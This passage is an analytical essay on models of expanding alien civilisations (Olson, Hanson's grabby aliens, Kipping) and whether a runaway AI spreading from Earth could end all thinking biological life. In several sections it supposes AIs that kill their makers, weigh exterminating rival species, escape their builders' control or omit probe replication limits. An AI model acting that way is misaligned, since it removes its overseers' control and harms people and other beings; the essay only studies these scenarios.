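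Olson bases the rate f on the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. Intelligence took roughly 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, and he expects such a planet to stay habitable for roughly 6 billion. Almost no expanders therefore appear until the universe is about 7.5 billion years old. He also assumes that every expander reaches the limits of technology before it sets out, so a latecomer never has better weapons or ships for taking territory from an earlier arrival. Most civilisations can stay at home without affecting the model, because they hold too little space to obstruct the expanders.

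In Olson's main scenario, frontiers move at half the speed of light, and expanders take 100 million years to make full use of a region after their first probes pass. One new expander appears per billion years in every cube of space about 4.6 billion light years on a side. With these values, expanders would already have taken 88 per cent of space. Olson chose the rate at which expanders appear to give convenient timescales, and he warns that this isn't his most probable scenario.

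In this scenario, an expander that set out today would end up with 0.31 cubic billion light years on average, or about 330,000 galaxies at the density implied by Ord's figures. That is about 1/65,000 of the volume that light leaving today could cover. A very early expander would get several hundred times as much territory as one that set out today.

Speed matters a great deal because V grows with the cube of v. The share of space that expanders fill depends on f × v³, so expanders that are a tenth as fast must be 1,000 times as common to fill the same share. Olson considers a universe where some expanders travel at half the speed of light and others at 1 per cent of it, with the slow ones 100,000 times as common. Even then, f × v³ for the slow ones is only about 0.8 times the value for the fast ones (100,000 × 0.02³).

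Only civilisations that start expanding late can make up for slightly slower ships by settling faster. Olson compares expanders that travel at 50 per cent of light speed and settle a region in 10 million years with expanders that travel at 52 per cent and need 100 million years. An early starter does better at 52 per cent, but once space is crowded the slower ships with the shorter settling time gain more, because journeys are short and settling takes up a larger share of the time before neighbours arrive.

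### Estimating the rate from our arrival date

The weak point of the 2015 model is that f is unknown. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion*, Olson (2018) tries to estimate it from the date when humanity appeared. Civilisations like ours can only arise in galaxies that expanders haven't reached. The more common expanders are, the sooner such galaxies run out, and the earlier the average civilisation like ours appears. For a given expansion speed, one can therefore look for the value of f that would make humanity's arrival average, or late by one or two standard deviations.

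Olson does this for nine speeds, those three arrival positions, and three assumptions about how often cosmic explosions, such as gamma-ray bursts, set back life in the early universe. That makes 81 scenarios. A typical result is about one expander per billion years in a sphere with a radius of 5 billion light years, which contains perhaps a hundred million large galaxies.

The formula also gives the share of space that would be full today in each case. X is proportional to f × v³ and is about 2.1 in the scenario where expanders hold 88 per cent. We scaled from that value to get the last column below.

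| Humanity's arrival among civilisations of its kind | Expanders per cubic billion light years per billion years | Share of space taken today |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.00015 | About 3% |
| One standard deviation late | 0.0020 | About 35% |
| Two standard deviations late | 0.0074 | About 79% |

*Frontiers at half of light speed, with no allowance for cosmic explosions.*

We therefore can't use this method to determine whether the universe is nearly empty or mostly taken. The result depends on how typical our arrival is, and we have only one arrival to go on. Olson reasonably considers an arrival two standard deviations from the average unlikely, but ruling that out still leaves a range from 3 to 35 per cent.

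### Grabby aliens

In Olson's calculation, if no civilisations expanded, the average civilisation would appear 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion. Our own date, just under 13.8 billion years, is then quite ordinary. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) start from the opposite impression, that we are suspiciously early.

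The disagreement comes from the treatment of small, long-lived stars and of hard steps, the unlikely events that must occur before advanced life can appear. Olson stops counting a planet after 6 billion years. But about 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting about 2,000 times as long, and the chance of completing the hard steps rises as a power of the time available. If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, Hanson and colleagues place us within the first 1 per cent of all advanced life for nearly any number of steps. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us within about the first 11 per cent.

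They explain this by the limited time civilisations may have to evolve. If expanders are going to take all of space fairly soon, the civilisations that would have evolved around small stars in the far future never will. The time at which we appeared is then much less unusual among civilisations that evolve in space no one has taken yet.

Hanson and colleagues call expanding civilisations "grabby". In their model, grabby civilisations all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they hold, never arise inside another's territory, and never die out unless another grabby civilisation displaces them. The chance that one has arisen in a given galaxy-sized volume by time t is (t/k)ⁿ, provided no other has already reached that volume. The model has only three parameters (the speed, k and n), and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we can observe.

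- **The power n** comes from the history of life on Earth. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left before it becomes uninhabitable for complex life, and life took about 0.4 billion years to appear. Hard steps should be evenly spaced on average, so in a habitable window of 5.4 billion years the first figure implies 3.9 steps and the second implies 12.5. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for n and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.
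- **The time constant k** decides when grabby civilisations appear. Hanson and colleagues assume that our descendants might become grabby within about 10 million years, so they treat today as a random draw from the dates when such civilisations are born.
- **The speed s** comes from the sky. Slow expanders would give us a long time to see their territories before they arrived, and we see none. Speeds below about a third of light speed fit this badly.

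Hanson and colleagues use a comparison to explain why our own date is evidence even though we haven't expanded and perhaps never will. If you stood on a strange planet and felt that you could jump 1.3 metres instead of the usual half-metre, you could tell that gravity was weak without jumping. The comparison is fair up to a point, but you know how strong your legs are. We don't know that humanity could ever become grabby, or that the civilisations that do expand started out at all like us.

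The simulation scatters 100 million possible starting points for civilisations at random through space and time. Working from the earliest, it deletes any that an expanding earlier civilisation would already have reached. The survivors are the grabby civilisations. The simulation then stretches or shrinks the timescale so that our date takes a given rank among theirs, with every rank equally likely.

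According to the published results, grabby civilisations now control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume. Each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, in a volume of roughly 0.05 to 15 cubic billion light years. These counts include many dwarf galaxies, so the average galaxy counted has only about 100 million stars, and the Milky Way is equivalent to about 1,000 of them. If our descendants expanded, they could meet another grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

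Meeting times vary widely within a single scenario. With frontiers moving at half the speed of light and n = 6, the first meeting comes within 490 million years in a quarter of cases and within 2.2 billion years in three-quarters. With frontiers moving at three-quarters of the speed of light and n = 12, those times fall to about 190 million and 880 million years.

The figure of 40 to 50 per cent depends on assuming that today is a random date among those when grabby civilisations are born. In the simulations, grabby civilisations hold between a third and a half of space on average at such dates, so anyone who makes this assumption will get an answer in that region, whatever astronomers find. The assumption may be right, but the figure isn't independent evidence for it.

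The deadline is also a weaker explanation for our early arrival than it seems, because it removes only part of the competition. Suppose that expanders take everything by 20 billion years after the Big Bang, and that planets first became habitable at 5 billion. A planet of a small star could then have had 15 billion years to produce intelligence, against about 5 billion for Earth. With six hard steps, its chance would be 3⁶, or 729, times Earth's, so we would still be unusual in living near a yellow star. Most of the puzzle disappears without any aliens if planets of small stars are barren or if there were few hard steps, and Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps.

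Whether we should expect other expanding civilisations within our reach depends on how we reason from our own existence. If we allow a wide range for every parameter and then account for what we observe, one common rule makes such civilisations almost certain, because it gives more weight to universes that contain many civilisations in our situation. Another rule is based only on how typical we are among the civilisations that exist. Under that rule, there is about an 85 per cent chance that no expanding civilisations are within our reach, although the conclusion reverses if small stars can support advanced life.

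### Kipping's threshold

Kipping set out to remove as many of these assumptions as possible. He leaves out hard steps, planet formation and settling times, and doesn't use our arrival date to estimate anything. Each galaxy starts out habitable and can become uninhabitable in two ways. Something may start spreading within it, at a constant rate λ, or a frontier may arrive from elsewhere at speed u. Either change is permanent. The share of galaxies still untouched is

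exp[−λ(t − t_start) − (4π/3) n λ u³ ∫ (∫ dt″/a(t″))³ dt′],

where n is the number of galaxies per unit of comoving volume and t_start is the earliest time at which anything can start to spread. The inner integral runs from t′ to t, and the outer one from t_start to t.

The first term covers galaxies ruined by expanders that arise within them. It keeps the model sensible when u is zero, since expanders that never leave their home galaxy can still fill it. The second term is Olson's formula with f replaced by nλ and v by u.

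In practice, the first term hardly matters. Kipping's half-full threshold for slow frontiers is one start per million galaxies. At that threshold, the two terms must add up to ln 2, or 0.69, and the first contributes only about 0.000001. A galaxy would therefore be almost 700,000 times as exposed to frontiers from outside as to one of its own.

That threshold assumes that expansion could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, and a later start raises it somewhat. The oldest small planets that Kipping cites orbit the star Kepler-444, which is about 11 billion years old. If no rocky planet formed before then, and intelligence never evolves faster than it did on Earth, nothing could start to spread until about 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang. Slow frontiers would then need one start per 240,000 galaxies to fill half of space. Kipping thinks these assumptions are too cautious, because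 it would be surprising if we had already found the oldest rocky planets and if humanity had evolved faster than any other intelligence.

Space goes sharply from nearly empty to nearly full as the rate λ rises. Both terms are proportional to λ, so if one rate leaves half of space untouched, a rate m times as high leaves (1/2)ᵐ of it untouched.

| Rate compared with the half-full rate | Share of galaxies untouched |
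|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 2 times | 25% |
| 5 times | 3% |
| 10 times | 0.1% |
| 34 times | About 1 in 17 billion |

A tenfold increase in the rate, from one start per 10¹⁷ stars to one per 10¹⁶, therefore cuts the untouched share from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Speed has an even stronger effect, because doubling u multiplies the second term by eight, which cuts the untouched share from 50 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

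This makes a half-full universe look like a coincidence, much as a half-occupied galaxy did in Kipping and Lewis's argument. The rates that leave between 0.1 and 93 per cent of galaxies untouched span only a factor of 100. Kipping considers whether our existence could still favour a partly filled universe, since an empty universe would have few observers and a full one would leave no room for them.

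In a universe that didn't expand, the time needed to fill half of space would be proportional to λ^(−1/4), where λ is the rate at which expanders appear. If expanders were 10,000 times rarer, filling half of space would take only ten times longer. In an expanding universe that contained only matter, the time would be proportional to λ^(−1/2), so it would take 100 times longer. Neither rule holds for the far future of our universe, because accelerating expansion limits how far expanders can spread. If they are rare enough, they will never fill half of space. Kipping stops his calculation at the present because the constant rate he assumes would make little sense once stars stop forming.

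### Many owners, or one with few victims

The models use different inputs, and only one of them offers a single estimate of how much of the universe is already taken.

| | Olson's main scenario | Hanson and colleagues | Kipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for the rate | Convenience | Humanity's arrival date | The rate that fills half of space |
| Frontier speed | Half of light speed | Probably above a third of light speed | 10% of light speed, or nearly light speed |
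| Share taken today | 88% | 40–50% | 50%, by choice |
| Final territory, in cubic billion light years | 0.31 for a start today | 0.05 to 15 | Not modelled |

If expanding civilisations are common, a single AI could not end all thinking biological life, because it would control only a small part of the universe. Territories in Hanson and colleagues' model are between about 1/1,300 and 1/380,000 of the volume that light from Earth could still reach, so an AI that set out from Earth would hold one of thousands.

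Many AIs could still end all thinking biological life between them, because in this model the expanders eventually take all of space, but taking most of it wouldn't be enough. To leave only about one of the 20 billion galaxies in the reachable universe untouched today, expanders would have to be 34 times as common as in the half-full case (last row of the table of rates).

The outcome would also depend on who owns the territories. Suppose that the reachable universe ends up with 1,300 territories, the smallest number that these estimates suggest, and that each owner independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being an AI that destroyed its makers. The chance that all 1,300 owners are such AIs is about 27 per cent. With 380,000 territories, it is practically zero. If at least one owner were not such an AI, biological life would survive, though it might be confined to a small part of space.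 For AIs to end all biological life this way, something would have to stop biological civilisations from ever expanding. There might be a technical obstacle that only machines can overcome, for example, or AIs might always destroy their makers before they can expand.

Machines might crowd out biological settlers without fighting them, by expanding faster. They wouldn't need to keep passengers alive, so they could use small probes and accelerate them harder. If equal numbers of AIs and biological civilisations expanded, the AIs at 90 per cent of light speed and the others at 10 per cent, the AIs could fill 9³, or 729, times as much space in a given time if nothing were in the way. The settlers would still keep whatever they had taken before the machines arrived if, as Olson assumes, nobody can seize occupied territory.

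If expanders are rare, an AI from Earth could take far more. In the case where humanity arrives at the average time and the AI spreads at half of light speed, other expanders would hold only about 3 per cent of space, and a new rival would appear within the AI's maximum range only once every two or three billion years. The AI might take most of the galaxies within that range. Whether it would find anyone there depends on why expanders are rare. The region would be nearly lifeless if civilisations seldom arise, but it could be full of victims if civilisations are common and almost all of them stay at home. Olson's and Kipping's calculations give the same answer in either case, because they include only civilisations that expand.

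Hanson and colleagues also consider civilisations that stay at home, which they call quiet. If frontiers move at near light speed and there are six hard steps, there would have to be more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for every grabby one for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. To expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to exceed 10 million, assuming quiet civilisations last a million years on average.

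Few quiet civilisations, meaning those that stayed at home, would be alive when an expander arrived. In the scenario with frontiers at half of light speed, 1 per cent of first meetings come within 19 million years, which suggests about 0.05 per cent within the first million. Those meetings are between two expanders approaching each other, so a quiet civilisation would usually wait longer. If there were 1,000 quiet civilisations for every expander, and each quiet one lasted a million years, an expander would on average find fewer than one alive. Most of the loss would be species that never evolved, unless quiet civilisations lasted for hundreds of millions of years.

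All of these calculations assume that a civilisation takes over everything its frontier passes, but real expansion could be patchier. Kipping cites a 1998 argument by Geoffrey Landis that if some colonies stop sending out new ones, large gaps can remain behind the frontier. Kipping expects this to matter less for machines than for living settlers, because machines don't need pleasant planets. He also mentions a proposal by Sagan and Newman that some civilisations might build machines to hunt down self-replicating probes, but Forgan found in 2019 that hunters generally wouldn't reduce the number of probes by much. Gaps matter more for the claim that an AI could end all thinking biological life than for the models, because a gap too small to affect an average could still contain thousands of inhabited worlds.

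None of the models shows that the expanders are AIs or that they kill anyone. Olson mentions an AI accident as one of several possible causes of expansion, alongside deliberate projects by living civilisations. Hanson and colleagues make no assumption about whether grabby civilisations fight or keep peaceful borders when they meet. They also allow that new civilisations might arise inside grabby territory, but their definition excludes these from the count. Kipping calls the spreading process an "infection" but requires only that the regions it reaches stop producing observers like us, and he says he doesn't mean literal sterilisation. A galaxy that counts as lost in his equation could therefore be lifeless or home to billions of people living under someone else's rule.

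## Would the civilisations it reached die?

An expanding AI could take over a galaxy and leave its inhabitants alive. It could also take over an uninhabited galaxy and, without killing anyone, prevent thinking species from ever evolving there. What happens to a world depends on the AI's goals for it, how far life there has developed, and whether anyone can fight back.

### Four outcomes

| Outcome | Example | Does thinking biological life end there? |
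|---|---|---|
| Deliberate destruction | Machines seek out species that might become rivals | Yes |
| Destruction as a side effect | The AI takes a planet's sunlight or breaks the planet up for material | Yes |
| Survival | The AI ignores a species or keeps it | No, for as long as this lasts |
| Prevention | The AI uses up a world before a thinking species evolves | Yes, though nobody who can think dies |

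Prevention counts because the claim includes species that would have evolved later. An AI could keep every thinking species it found and still prevent new ones from evolving by using up all the other planets. Thinking life would then last only as long as the species it had kept.

In *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), the space scientist and novelist David Brin considered "deadly probes", self-replicating machines that destroy other civilisations soon after those civilisations discover radio. A lecturer summarising the paper supposes that one civilisation in 10,000 is paranoid or hates outsiders. A single release of such machines could then silence a galaxy where intelligence was common. In *Xenology*, Brin adds that a civilisation might release them by accident. Both versions resemble Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories, about machines ordered to find and destroy all life.

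Machines that attack only after detecting a radio signal would not end all thinking life. Humans lived for about 300,000 years before anyone built a radio. Most thinking species could have long histories before an attack, and new ones would keep evolving. To end all thinking life, the machines would have to attack at the first sign of intelligence, or sterilise planets well before that.

An AI might attack early to prevent competition. Let q be the chance that a species becomes a serious rival, D the damage it would then do, and K what the AI would give up by destroying it now, including any benefit of keeping it. Destroying the species is worthwhile for the AI if q × D is greater than K. K could be tiny for an advanced AI facing a species that has only stone tools. But the AI could leave a few machines to watch the planet and intervene if necessary, which would remove most of the risk and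 use few resources. Fear of rivals is therefore a good reason to control a young species but a weaker reason to exterminate it.

A runaway AI could also destroy a civilisation as a side effect, without any motive to kill it. The summary of Brin's paper describes space-dwellers who break up worlds for material, and settlers who exploit planets and then abandon them. Native life might recover after the settlers left, but it could not if machines stayed or the planet had been broken up.

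### What the AI would have found on Earth

Even an AI with a rule against destroying living things might destroy nearly all future thinking life, depending on which living things the rule protected. Suppose it had reached Earth at a random time in the planet's 4.5-billion-year history.

| What the AI spares | How long Earth has qualified | Chance that it would have spared Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Any planet with life | About 4.1 billion years | 91% |
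| Planets with animals | About 600 million years | 13% |
| Planets with a species like ours | About 300,000 years | 1 in 15,000 |
| Planets with radio | About 130 years | 1 in 35 million |

Even an AI that protected every thinking species would almost certainly have used up the Earth before any evolved here. An AI that protected all life would have been much safer for us, but it would still not protect planets where life had yet to begin.

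### Reasons to leave a species alone

De Visscher expects an AI to see an unrelated biological intelligence as neither a threat nor a resource. He thinks the AI would ignore or study it, partly because biological civilisations would be too sparse to compete for much. He offers this as a reasonable assumption, not a result of his calculations, in a section he calls speculative at best.

The assumption depends on the kind of AI he has in mind. His example is a machine that people send out to find habitable planets and make them suitable for humans. It spreads thinly, uses resources efficiently and still serves its makers' survival. An AI that had killed its makers and wanted as much energy as possible might want a planet even if it had no use for the inhabitants.

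De Visscher also suggests that an AI might leave a species alone until the species built its own AI, which could contain useful new algorithms. The visiting AI could then take those algorithms and have no further reason to spare the species.

A better argument for survival is that sparing one planet costs very little. The share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit:

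πr² / (4πd²) = (6,371 km)² / [4 × (149.6 million km)²], or about 1 part in 2.2 billion.

The Earth also contains only about 0.2 per cent of the material in the Sun's planets. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan needs Mercury but not the Earth, so an AI could send out its probes and leave the Earth in place. To let sunlight reach the Earth, it would have to keep a gap in its swarm of solar collectors, and the gap would waste somewhat more light than the Earth receives. Without the gap, the collectors' waste heat might still warm the planet, but plants could not photosynthesise in infrared light.

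An AI that placed no value on life would gain nothing by sparing it, so it would have no reason to give up even one part in 2.2 billion. The share's small size matters if the AI places some slight value on living things, or has some other small reason to keep them. An AI with many goals is more likely to have such a reason than one whose only goal is to maximise computing power.

Knowledge is the most plausible thing a weak civilisation could trade. An AI could take metals and energy, but it might not be able to predict everything a separately evolved species would invent. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), the historian of astronomy Steven Dick suggests that advanced machines would keep studying young cultures out of curiosity, because these may have developed science and technology in unusual ways. Brin considered whether aliens might avoid contact so as not to spoil a future source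 of information.

An AI might get most of this knowledge by copying a civilisation's records and scanning its inhabitants, and it would probably learn less from the thousandth species than from the first. Curiosity therefore might not lead it to spare every species. But if it kept even a few alive for study, it would not have ended all thinking biological life.

An AI might also spare other civilisations because it feared meeting a more powerful one that would punish it for exterminating them. Distance weakens this deterrent. A neighbour a billion light years away could not see the killing for at least a billion years, and its response would take even longer to arrive. The neighbour might also be another AI that had a similar record or didn't care. The same fear could instead make the AI take resources faster and destroy potential enemies sooner.

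These reasons affect the one-AI and many-AIs routes differently. A single AI could apply one policy everywhere, so if it has a 1 per cent chance of sparing anyone, there is a 99 per cent chance that it spares nobody. But if 1,300 AIs each own a territory containing at least one thinking species, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of sparing someone, the chance that none does is 0.99¹³⁰⁰, about 1 in 500,000.

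### Could older civilisations resist?

An AI from Earth might find civilisations millions of years ahead of it. Dick estimates that intelligence could have first appeared 7.5 billion years ago in the universe and 4 to 5 billion years ago in our galaxy. If the ages of civilisations were spread evenly over 5 billion years, the chance that a given one was within 10,000 years of the newcomer's age would be about 4 in a million. Nearly every encounter would be between very unequal powers, unless both had reached the limits of technology.

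A prepared defender would have a large advantage over the first probes. It could use the power of a whole star against a machine that weighed a few tonnes and had to brake on arrival. It might also see the launch. A probe from D light years away, travelling at a fraction v of light speed, arrives D × (1/v − 1) years after the light from its launch. From 1,000 light years away, the warning would be 1,000 years at half light speed, 250 years at 80 per cent and 10 years at 99 per cent.

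The AI could first settle the surrounding stars, then attack with a thousand times the defender's energy. Olson's assumption that nobody can seize occupied territory is plausible for two mature expanders, but much less so for a civilisation that stayed at one star. A species without advanced technology could do nothing with the warning.

Resistance also depends on what the defenders' own AIs did. A civilisation old enough to fight off a superintelligence has probably built one. If that AI killed its makers, it might successfully defend its territory, but no biological civilisation would be left to protect. The more often superintelligences kill their makers, the more attackers there are and the fewer biological civilisations survive to resist them.

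### Restraining the replicators

Sagan and Newman argued in 1983 that intelligent species would refuse to build self-replicating probes. According to Centauri Dreams, they were answering the physicist Frank Tipler, who had concluded from the absence of such probes that there were no other civilisations. Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did. Probes that multiplied so quickly would consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw materials and endanger their makers and everyone else, so any species able to build them would recognise that doing so was suicidal.

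The argument is about what prudent builders would do, so it gives little reassurance about an AI that has escaped its builders' control. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilisations don't make decisions as one. With advanced enough technology, a very small group could break a ban that everyone else obeyed.

Hunting down dangerous probes, as Sagan and Newman also proposed, would be hard for other civilisations to do without creating the same danger. The hunters would have to copy themselves or they would soon be hopelessly outnumbered, and if they copied themselves they might get out of control too.

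Forgan's simulation is relevant to this idea, but only by analogy. His predators are probes that have mutated and started to eat other probes for parts, and nobody sends them to keep order. He placed 500 stars at random in a ring around the centre of the galaxy, linked them into a network and started with a small number of ordinary probes and predators at one star. Both then spread along the links. At each star, their numbers follow the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for animals such as foxes and rabbits:

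- change in ordinary probes = bR(1 − R/K) − cRP + arrivals − departures
- change in predators = eRP − mP + arrivals − departures

R is the number of ordinary probes and P the number of predators, both in thousands. K is the number of ordinary probes the star could support without predators. The constant b is the ordinary probes' growth rate, and m is the predators' death rate. The constants c and e describe how predation reduces the number of ordinary probes and increases the number of predators.

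In the basic version, b is 0.6, c is 1.33, e and m are both 1, and K is 20, with time in millions of years. If we ignore travel between stars, the equations balance when R = m/e and P = (b/c)(1 − R/K). This gives about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators at each star. Predators keep the number of ordinary probes 95 per cent below the 20,000 that each star could support, but half a million remain across the network.

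Forgan also varied how quickly probes multiplied, how many each star could support and how readily they moved on. Some versions settled into a steady state, while others kept oscillating over millions of years. Large numbers of ordinary probes survived in all of them, so he concluded that predators don't explain why we see no probes. Even a 95 per cent reduction would probably be too small to protect living worlds, because a single surviving probe could start mining a planet.

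Forgan's predators starve without other probes to eat. In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022), Chen, Ni and Ong let the predators mine raw material as well, since a mutated probe would probably keep that ability. As long as the predators could grow from raw material faster than they died, they drove the original probes to extinction and then multiplied as quickly as the originals had.

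Hunters that can also live on raw materials might win, but the galaxy would then be full of hunters. Living planets would benefit only if the hunters still left them alone after many generations of copying. Chen and colleagues also found that predators which ate only other probes would limit the total number of probes. They consider this a fault to avoid when designing probes for exploration, but a civilisation that wanted to contain its probes might choose it.

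Hunters would also have trouble arriving in time. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) treats the original probes as a growing disc and the hunters as a second disc that starts later inside it. If both travel at the same speed and spend the same time copying themselves, the second disc never catches up with the first. Hunters that spent less time copying might overtake the probes in one direction, but not in all directions at once. Hunters that left the AI's home a century after its probes would reach every world along the way a century after the probes did. Under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, an AI can dismantle a planet the size of Mercury in 31 years, so hunters could save a world only if they were already stationed there or came from somewhere closer.

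### Rulers who let life evolve

A civilisation that had already spread quietly through a region would not have that problem. Under the "silent cosmic rulers" proposal, expanders take over large volumes of space without visibly changing them. They let life and intelligence evolve but intervene before any species can rival their technology. They might do so to learn from young civilisations, to hide from other expanders, or to keep their own distant colonies from drifting apart and fighting.

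If such rulers held the space around Earth, they might stop an AI from leaving the solar system. Thinking species could keep evolving under their rule, with a limit on how powerful they could become. The rulers could be AIs that had killed their own makers long ago. They would have ended one biological civilisation but preserved many others, so thinking biological life would still survive within their territory.

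This kind of survival depends on the rulers' reasons for restraint. If they stayed quiet to avoid attention and then met a hostile expander anyway, they might start using every planet they had left alone. They might also police young civilisations by destroying each one just before it built a superintelligence, so new species would keep appearing but none would last.

Nobody has shown that any civilisation would behave like this. One that left most of its resources untouched might lose territory to neighbours that used everything. But light machines might let it spread just as fast without large industrial projects, and an early start could give it too much territory for others to take.

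### Machines may already have replaced most civilisations

Dick suggests that an expanding AI might instead find few biological civilisations, because most had already become machines. He bases this on what he calls the Intelligence Principle, which holds that societies try to preserve and improve intelligence above all else, and will improve it whenever they can. Since machines can improve much faster than brains evolve, technological civilisations should become "postbiological" within a few hundred or a few thousand years.

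He then compares that short biological phase with a possible lifetime of a billion years. If civilisations are biological for 1,000 years out of a billion, only one in a million will be biological at any given time. An AI that reached a million technological civilisations would then find one that was still biological.

That ratio depends heavily on how long machine civilisations are assumed to last. If they usually lasted 100,000 years, the biological share would be 1 in 100. Dick also counts only technological civilisations. Humans were thinking for about 300,000 years before they had computers, and if other species take as long, there would be about 300 thinking biological species without advanced technology for every one with it. An AI could still find many victims, most of them unable to resist.

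The Intelligence Principle is an extrapolation. Dick acknowledges that social scientists have no theory of cultural evolution that could predict even our own future. People might also build intelligent machines and go on living alongside them instead of being replaced.

If Dick is right, thinking biological life could largely disappear without a war. He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to displace humanity, and Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to move their minds into computers willingly. If everyone on a planet did so, thinking biological life would end there, though the people might say they had survived. That would be a peaceful version of the own-AI route, which would have to happen in every civilisation to end all such life.

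### Expansion with a well-behaved AI

Humans with an obedient AI could displace other species as thoroughly as a runaway AI could, although the claim would be false because humans would survive. An obedient AI would protect aliens only if its makers wanted it to. De Visscher's friendly AI would look for habitable planets and adapt them for humans, and other life is most likely to exist or evolve on those planets. According to the summary of Brin's paper, settlers would likewise suppress native life unless they were extremely careful.

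A more considerate expansion would have to protect worlds with simple life, and lifeless worlds where life could still begin, as well as inhabited planets. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars and 10 billion planets like the young Earth, staying out of those planetary systems entirely could mean giving up as much as a tenth of the galaxy. Leaving each planet only the sunlight that reaches it would mean giving up about 1 part in 20 billion of the galaxy's starlight, but the expanders would then have to work around the planets without disturbing their orbits or climates.

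They would also need to keep their machines under control. In *The prospect of von neumann probes*, Ellery describes a safeguard based on the limit on how many times most animal cells can divide. Each probe would carry a counter, and its memory would degrade once its line had copied itself a set number of times. If the number of probes doubled with each generation, a limit of 20 generations would allow about a million probes, while producing one for every star in the Milky Way would take 38. Cancer cells sometimes escape the natural limit, and Ellery accepts that probes would need several layers of protection. A misaligned AI would have good reason to leave out the counter.

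Science Frontiers quotes Brin's hope that some ancient culture taught later spacefarers to respect the hidden potential of life, so that the galaxy is quiet the way adults are quiet around a nursery. If life elsewhere develops at the pace it did here, spacefarers who followed this tradition and found a planet like the newly formed Earth would have to leave it alone for about 4.5 billion years before intelligent life evolved there.

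## What the absence of visible aliens shows

Nobody seems to have faced that choice about the Earth. Its neighbouring planets are intact, nothing has dimmed its Sun, and astronomers have found no clear sign of large-scale industry anywhere else. This evidence supports a narrower conclusion than that runaway AIs are very rare or harmless, because a world that an AI had consumed would have no astronomers.

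### The Hart-Tipler inference

In 1975 Michael Hart argued from the absence of aliens on Earth, which he called "Fact A", that the galaxy contains no other technological civilisations. Frank Tipler made a similar argument in 1980, with self-replicating probes in place of Hart's living settlers. Their inference has four steps:

1. One civilisation could fill the galaxy in much less time than the galaxy has existed.
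2. If any civilisation had launched suitable probes long ago, some would be here.
3. None is here.
4. So nobody in the galaxy launched them long ago.

The first step is sound if such probes are possible. Published estimates of the time needed range from about 650,000 to 300 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age.

In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Keith Wiley quantifies the second step by estimating how many probes should be in the solar system now. He multiplies the number of societies that have ever arisen, counting colonies separately (100,000 to 10 billion), by the share that send probes (at least a tenth), the missions each sends (1 to 10) and the share of the galaxy each mission reaches (at least a hundredth). The result is between 100 and 100 billion probes. Wiley calls this absurd and takes it as a measure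 of how serious the Fermi paradox is. But he bases the first factor on other people's guesses about how common civilisations are, which is the very thing the argument is meant to establish. If we are alone in the galaxy, the expected number of probes is zero and there is no paradox.

Freitas, who designed the self-reproducing probe described earlier, objected in 1985 that the argument assumes that aliens would certainly launch probes, that the probes would still be in the solar system, and that we would have noticed them. The last assumption is doubtful for a small, dormant machine in the asteroid belt, but much safer for an AI that turns planets into solar collectors. Fact A is therefore good evidence that no resource-hungry AI spread through the Milky Way long ago, but poor evidence against small, dormant probes.

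Hart and Tipler also went beyond the fourth step, arguing that because nobody launched probes, no other civilisations exist. Whether that follows depends on how often civilisations launch them. If each civilisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of filling the galaxy with probes, the absence of probes makes it unlikely that there have been more than about 300 civilisations. If the chance is one in a million, that figure rises to about 3 million.

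### Could an expansion have missed us?

Perhaps expanders exist but have left gaps, and we live in one. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox: An Approach Based on Percolation Theory*, models colonization with the mathematics of how a liquid seeps through porous rock. He assumes that ships have a maximum range, and that messages between stars take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. Each colony goes on to found others with probability P, and otherwise never does.

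The outcome depends on how P compares with a critical value. If P is below it, the expansion dies out after a limited number of colonies. If P is well above it, settlers fill nearly everything and leave only small voids, surrounded by colonies that have stopped expanding. If P is close to it, filled and empty regions can both be any size, so the Earth could be in a large empty one.

Suppose each active colony can reach five new stars, and each colony it founds has a probability P of being active. On average 5P of those colonies will be active, so the expansion dies out if P is below 0.2. (Real stars share neighbours, which raises the threshold.) If P is 0.9, a star with six neighbours stays empty only if all six colonies are inactive, which happens about once in a million cases. Large voids are therefore likely only if P happens to be near the threshold. The result depends as much on what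 colonists decide to do as on the limits set by physics, although Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XV* presents Landis's argument as one about physical limits.

Landis's model is a poor fit for machines because it treats colonies as independent on the grounds that cultures drift apart, whereas copies of an AI might all keep the goal that made the first one expand. Copying errors could change some of them, but Wiley doubts that this would happen often. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through roughly 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop a malignant cancer. The comparison suggests that most copies could keep going, but it doesn't show that a replicating machine would be safe, since a single bad copy could do great harm.

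A later simulation also counts against large voids. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes a model in which colonies turn back to fill the spaces behind the frontier. This slows the frontier, but the modellers still found it highly unlikely that Earth lies in a void large enough to have stayed undiscovered.

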